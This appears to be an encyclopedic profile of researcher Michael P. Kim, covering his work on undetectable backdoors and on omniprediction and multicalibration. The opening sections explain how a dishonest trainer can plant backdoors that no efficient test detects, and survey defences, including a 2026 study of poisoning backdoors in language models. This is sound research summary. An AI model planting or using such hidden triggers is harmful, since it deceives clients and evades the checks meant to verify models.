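Kim's other paper with Goldwasser from this period, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model that only someone with a secret can set off. Their co-authors were Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, and Or Zamir, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

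Undetectable backdoors are a practical worry when training is outsourced. A bank that pays another company to train its loan model can check the model's accuracy on past customers, but a backdoor that affects only very rare applications won't show up in that check. Zamir said in IAS's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022) that trusting somebody else to train a network and using it as received is "inherently dangerous". In the abstract for a 2023 talk at UChicago CS, Kim described undetectable backdoors as a serious challenge for building trust in machine learning.

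The result also matters for research on robustness. Many models have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them, and researchers want to certify that a given model has none. Suppose a training method always produced models without adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, the result would be a second model that no efficient test could tell apart from the first but that had an adversarial example near every input. A certifier that approved the first model and rejected the second would detect the backdoor, contradicting the assumption that it is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock", and the reasoning also applies to training methods that nobody has invented yet. It rules out only certificates based on examining the finished model, so evidence about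 how the model was trained could still help.

The theorem has two versions. The first covers any classifier, but guarantees only that the backdoor stays hidden from people who feed the model inputs and look at the outputs; someone who examined the model's internals might notice something odd. The second holds even against a defender who can inspect every detail of the trained model, but the 2022 paper proves it only for certain simple networks with a single hidden layer, whereas modern networks have many layers and adjust all of them during training.

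Outside experts mostly saw the paper as a foundation for later work. In the Quanta Magazine article *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Ankur Moitra of MIT called it "very thought-provoking" and hoped it would be a step towards more complicated models. Aleksander Mądry, also at MIT, wasn't surprised by the result. He thought it a fairly elegant justification of intuitions that the field had never rigorously established, and he warned that proofs about multilayer networks are much harder. Kim told the magazine that fields "grow apart" as they specialize, and that he wanted to bring cryptography and machine learning back together.

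*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to deep networks. It also points out that the 2022 paper doesn't examine whether an attacker without the secret could find equally strong adversarial examples. Ordinary models are often easy to fool already, and in those cases the secret may give an attacker little advantage.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

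Zamir told Quanta that he didn't want people to conclude that they should avoid machine learning. He compared a possible defence to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not your hands are dirty. The 2022 paper had already considered several defences that don't depend on detection. A trainer could supply a mathematical proof of having followed the agreed procedure, but producing it takes far more work than the training, and it is unclear what the proof should cover when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise. The client could train the delivered model a little further, but some backdoors survive that. Adding random noise to each input can work if the client knows how large the attacker's changes will be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

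Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed the sanitizer idea without Kim in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They start from a much older trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, even if the program is wrong about x + y itself and no one knows which inputs are faulty.

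The same reasoning applies to a backdoored model. Its trainer can corrupt the answers for selected applicants, but corrupting a large share of them would ruin the model's measured accuracy. The defence therefore queries the model about randomly chosen points and combines the answers into a prediction for the applicant. Noise-based defences query only close neighbours of the applicant, all of which the attacker could also have corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their approach works when the true outcome is close to a linear or polynomial function of a person's attributes. For another class of rules, including shallow decision trees and rules that use only a few attributes, they can produce a clean replacement for the whole model. None of the methods requires access to the model's internals.

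The defence's weak point is its assumption that the ground truth is close to a polynomial. A bank has no guarantee that this holds for loan repayment, and the proofs don't cover cases where it doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real models. The defence must also require fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, because otherwise the client could do that instead.

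Defenders can do more when the attacker is less powerful. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult before an attack has happened. The theorem also doesn't cover the 2022 backdoors, because the attacker in that work controls the training process itself.

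## Cornell: one predictor for many decisions

Cornell's college of computing and information science announced 11 new faculty members in 2023. Three started that autumn, and Kim was among the eight due "in coming semesters", according to the release in India Education Diary. By 2025 he was publishing with Cornell's Robert Kleinberg and Kleinberg's doctoral student Princewill Okoroafor on omniprediction, which Kim had begun to study in Berkeley. A gift to the college's partnership with LinkedIn supported that research.

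### One risk score, two lenders

A *loss function* measures how bad an action is, given the outcome that follows. Suppose a predictor estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.3, and two lenders would each earn 1,000 dollars if she repaid. If she defaulted, a bank that holds collateral would lose 1,500 dollars, while an online lender with no collateral would lose 5,000. The bank expects to gain 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,500 = 250 dollars, so it makes the loan. The online lender expects to lose 800 dollars, so it refuses. The bank should lend when the risk is below 0.4, and the online lender when it is below about 0.17. Each cut-off depends only on that lender's own gains and losses.

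In machine learning, people usually train a separate model for each loss function, because a model built for one lender may be useless to another. Suppose an applicant's risk of default equals her debts divided by the sum of her debts and savings. The bank should then refuse anyone whose debts exceed two-thirds of her savings, and a simple model trained for the bank might score applicants by debts minus two-thirds of savings, with lower scores being safer. Ann has debts of 10,000 and savings of 60,000, so she scores −30,000. Beth has debts of 30,000 and savings of 100,000, so she scores about −36,700 and looks safer than Ann. But Ann's risk is 14% and Beth's is 23%, so the online lender should accept Ann and refuse Beth, which no cut-off on the bank's scale can do.

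In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed training a single predictor for a whole class of loss functions. In their motivating example, the same prediction of infection might help decide whether someone can go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and nobody can yet specify the costs of future treatments.

For a loss function ℓ, let k<sub>ℓ</sub>(v) be the action with the lowest expected cost when the outcome has probability v. For the lenders, this just means comparing v with a cut-off. A predictor p is an *omnipredictor* for a class L of loss functions and a comparison class H of decision rules if, for every ℓ in L,

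$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\bigr]\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,h(x))\bigr]+\varepsilon .$$

The predictor on the left has to stay the same for every loss function, even though the best rule on the right can change. Adjusting its predictions for a new lender takes no new data.

The true probabilities would satisfy this definition for any losses and rules, but no algorithm can learn them in general. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor satisfies the definition for all convex loss functions that don't change too abruptly. A loss is convex if each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the one before. The result was surprising because multicalibration came from research on fairness and its definition doesn't involve loss functions.

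### Swapping real outcomes for simulated ones

Kim's first paper on omniprediction, which he wrote at Berkeley, gives a much more direct explanation of why this works. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the real and simulated worlds from Kim's earlier work with Dwork, with outcomes y and ỹ respectively. In the simulated world, the scores are the true probabilities by construction, so no rule can beat acting on them. The proof swaps real outcomes for simulated ones, uses this fact, and swaps back:

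$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))] &\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,k_\ell(p(x)))]+\varepsilon\\
&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,h(x))]+\varepsilon\\
&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,h(x))]+2\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires *decision OI*, meaning that acting on the predictor's scores gives about the same loss in both worlds. The last line requires *hypothesis OI*, the same condition for following each rule h in the comparison class. Together they imply *loss OI*, meaning that the difference between the loss from following h and the loss from acting on the scores is about the same in both worlds.

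Both conditions turn out to be familiar. Write Δℓ(t) for the extra cost of action t when the outcome is 1 instead of 0. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,h(x))]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,h(x))]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta\ell(h(x))\,(y-p(x))\bigr].$$

For the online lender, Δℓ is 6,000 dollars for lending (a loss of 5,000 instead of a gain of 1,000) and zero for refusing. If h is the rule "lend to homeowners", hypothesis OI only requires the average predicted risk among homeowners to be about right, which is multiaccuracy with a group for each rule. Decision OI concerns the people the lender itself would approve, those with scores below 0.17, and ordinary calibration guarantees it.

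So for yes-or-no rules like these, full multicalibration can be replaced by *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population and takes much less computation. If a weak learner guarantees an advantage of σ over guessing, the best known algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy calls it about 1/σ² times, against 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration with error α. When σ and α are both 0.1, that is about 100 calls instead of a million, ignoring constants.

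The shortcut also works for the losses behind linear and logistic regression. For other losses, the groups may have to depend on both the loss and the rule, and finding errors in those groups can require a more powerful learner. Multicalibration still has the advantage of covering all convex losses with only a weak learner for H.

### A different rule at every score

All known omnipredictors relied on some form of multicalibration or multiaccuracy, which raised the question of whether omniprediction required it. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) answered this question for a more demanding version of omniprediction in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*. The paper lists Kim at Cornell, but according to a footnote he finished the work in Berkeley.

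*Swap agnostic learning* is a game in which a learner chooses a predictor and an adversary then picks, for each score, the best rule in H for the people who received it. The adversary can use one rule for people at 0.3 and a different one for people at 0.6, while an ordinary agnostic learner only has to compete with one rule for everybody. In *swap omniprediction*, the adversary can also choose a different loss function for each score.

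Suppose 100 self-employed applicants have a score of 0.3 but default at a rate of 0.5. The adversary can change their scores to 0.5 and leave everyone else's alone, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the 100. To prevent this, the learner needs multicalibration, which means that no group in the collection has an outcome rate noticeably different from its score.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold proved that swap agnostic learning, swap omniprediction and a swap version of multicalibration are equivalent. The swap version of multicalibration is nearly the same as the original, and the 2017 algorithm already achieves it. The equivalence therefore gives multicalibration its first definition in terms of minimizing loss. But swap omniprediction is strictly stronger than ordinary omniprediction, so the result didn't show whether a lender who only wants low costs needs any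 of the fairness conditions.

### The price of full calibration

Omniprediction was already possible in principle, but it needed an enormous amount of data. The method in the 2022 paper had a *sample complexity* (the number of data points needed to get the error down to ε) of about 1/ε¹⁰, whereas learning to minimize a single loss takes about 1/ε². With ε at 0.1, that is ten billion data points compared with 100, ignoring constants and the complexity of the rules. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) closed almost the whole gap.

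They start with an online problem in which, in each of T rounds, a forecaster sees a person, announces a probability and then learns the outcome, which an adversary may have chosen. The forecaster's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best rule in hindsight. For a single loss function, the forecaster can keep regret to about √T, so the average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

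The bottleneck was full calibration, which can't be achieved at that rate. Other researchers had already proved that an adversary can force total calibration error to grow faster than √T, so any method that achieves omniprediction through full calibration has the same limitation.

Full calibration also checks more than a lender needs. It tests every score separately, whereas a lender only cares which side of its cut-off an applicant falls on. Okoroafor and colleagues therefore replace it with *proper calibration*, which only considers errors that matter for *proper* losses, those for which reporting the true probability is an optimal strategy. Up to a factor of two, this is equivalent to requiring, for every cut-off θ,

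$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sgn}(\theta-p(x))\,(y-p(x))]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where sgn is +1 for people who score below the cut-off and −1 for people above it.

Suppose a predictor uses 100 different scores between 0.1 and 0.9, each for 1% of applicants, and the scores are alternately five percentage points too high and too low. The full calibration error is 0.05, but neighbouring errors cancel on each side of any cut-off, leaving at most 0.0005, the contribution of a single score. A lender that acts on these scores will therefore have total costs almost exactly equal to those the scores imply. Considering only proper losses loses no generality here, because any loss behaves like a proper one when the lender chooses the best action for each score.

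The algorithm keeps a weight for every cut-off and for every pair of a loss and a rule, and raises the weights of the conditions it has violated most. In each round, it looks for two neighbouring scores where the weighted total of the conditions changes sign, and picks one of the two at random. A default would increase the error at one of these scores, and a repayment would increase it at the other. The expected errors nearly cancel whichever happens. For finite classes, the resulting regret is at most a constant times

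$$\sqrt{T\,\log\bigl(|H|\,|L|\,T\bigr)} .$$

A refined version also handles infinite classes of loss functions, including all bounded convex losses, with regret of about √(T log |H|). Apart from a small logarithmic factor, this matches the best possible regret for a single loss. Garg and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a rate was possible, but only in a restricted setting.

To learn from a fixed dataset, the algorithm treats the data as a sequence of rounds and outputs a random mixture of the predictors it used in those rounds. This reduces the number of samples needed from about 1/ε¹⁰ to about d/ε², where d measures the combined complexity of the losses and rules. Learning a predictor for a thousand lenders with different costs therefore takes hardly more data than learning one for a single lender.

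But the version that achieves this rate has to consider the rules more or less one by one, which is impractical for a large class. Okoroafor and colleagues also give a version that runs efficiently if a standard learning algorithm can find the best-fitting rule, but its general data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴. Both versions produce randomized predictors, and the paper leaves open whether the randomness is necessary.

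### Answers from other researchers

Over the next two years, other groups settled several of these questions. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) proved that calibrated multiaccuracy is harder than omniprediction when full calibration is required. After n data points, the error for calibrated multiaccuracy can't generally shrink faster than n^(−2/5), while omniprediction achieves about n^(−1/2). The two parts of the condition conflict because checking calibration requires many people at each score, which limits the predictor to a few different scores, while multiaccuracy may require many scores to capture the differences between people.

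Multicalibration is harder still. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that it takes about 1/ε³ data points, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better. The hard cases in the proof have roughly 1/ε kinds of people, whose probabilities rise in steps from one kind to the next, and a small collection of groups that forces the predictor to find those steps. Learning one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and doing so for each of the 1/ε kinds suggests a total of 1/ε³. The bound applies when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, 1/ε² is enough.

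The table omits constants, logarithms and the complexity of the groups or rules. The multicalibration figures measure error as the average gap between scores and outcome rates in the worst-off group, weighted by the group's size.

| Goal | Data needed | With ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimize one loss | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Omniprediction, 2022 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| Omniprediction, 2025 method | 1/ε² | 100 |
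| Multicalibration, 2017 method | 1/ε⁷ | 10 million |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 1,000 |

The optimal methods for multicalibration also gave randomized predictions, so two identical applicants could get different scores because of a coin toss. This is awkward for something that began as a fairness condition. Fixing the coin tosses in advance doesn't always work. Suppose 300 identical applicants all repay and another 300 identical applicants all default. A randomized predictor can assign a default risk of 1/3 to 200 of the repayers and 100 of the defaulters, and 2/3 to everyone else. Both scores are calibrated because they match the default rates of the applicants who receive them. If identical applicants must receive the same score, no assignment of those two scores is calibrated.

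Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, proved that predictors that use no randomness can match the best randomized ones for both multicalibration and omniprediction, up to logarithmic factors. Okoroafor and colleagues had left this question open, and Gibbs and Tibshirani had already answered it for proper losses. Noarov and Roth's method estimates a range for each kind of person's true probability, which is narrow for common kinds and wide for rare ones, and only allows scores near that range. It then fixes the coin tosses. Common kinds have little randomness left to fix, and each rare kind is too small a part of the population to matter much.

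The question from the 2023 swap paper wasn't answered until October 2026, when *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, by Casacuberta, Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, proved that ordinary omniprediction requires no form of group fairness. An omnipredictor doesn't even have to get the average risk of the whole population right.

Suppose half of all applicants are certain to default and half are certain to repay, but no rule in H can tell them apart any better than guessing. Giving everyone 0.5 is then an omnipredictor. Now raise the score of every defaulter to 1 and leave the repayers at 0.5. Every score is at least as close to the truth as before, so costs can't rise, and the new predictor is an omnipredictor too. But its average predicted risk is 0.75, when only half the applicants default. (Finding the defaulters takes more computing power than the rules in H have, but the definition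 of an omnipredictor doesn't forbid that.)

Loss OI differs because a lender can always refuse, and the loss from refusing is the same whatever the applicant would have done. Comparing the predictor with the rule "refuse everyone" therefore isolates the loss from acting on the predictor's scores. Loss OI requires this loss to be about the same in both worlds, which is decision OI. Subtracting this requirement from the other comparisons gives hypothesis OI. Casacuberta and colleagues conclude that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, provided the loss has a neutral action such as refusing.

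A bank can therefore buy an omnipredictor and get good decisions by its own standards without any assurance that the scores are fair to particular groups. It has to ask for that assurance separately. Most existing omnipredictors provide some of it anyway, because their algorithms rely on loss OI or multicalibration. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that relying on these may make the algorithms less efficient. The 2025 method already uses close to the minimum amount of data, so any large gain in efficiency would probably have to come from reducing computation.

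### Other papers and public statements

Kim has also worked on predictions that affect the outcomes they predict, as when a high risk score leads to a higher interest rate and makes default more likely. He and Juan Perdomo extended the loss OI approach to this setting in a 2023 conference paper, *Making Decisions Under Outcome Performativity*. The bibliography *Michael P. Kim* lists 2024 papers on two other subjects. One uses multiaccuracy to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people when the population may change, and another, from the cryptography conference CRYPTO, is about certifying private probabilistic mechanisms.

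His public comments on the risks of AI have mostly concerned the subjects of his own research. The abstract for his March 2023 talk at Princeton University mentions concerns that prediction algorithms may behave badly, especially towards people from marginalized groups. The speaker biography in Princeton's *Foundations of Responsible Machine Learning* (2023) describes his research as addressing basic questions about how to use such algorithms appropriately. He appears to have said little in public about AI regulation or the dangers of more advanced systems.
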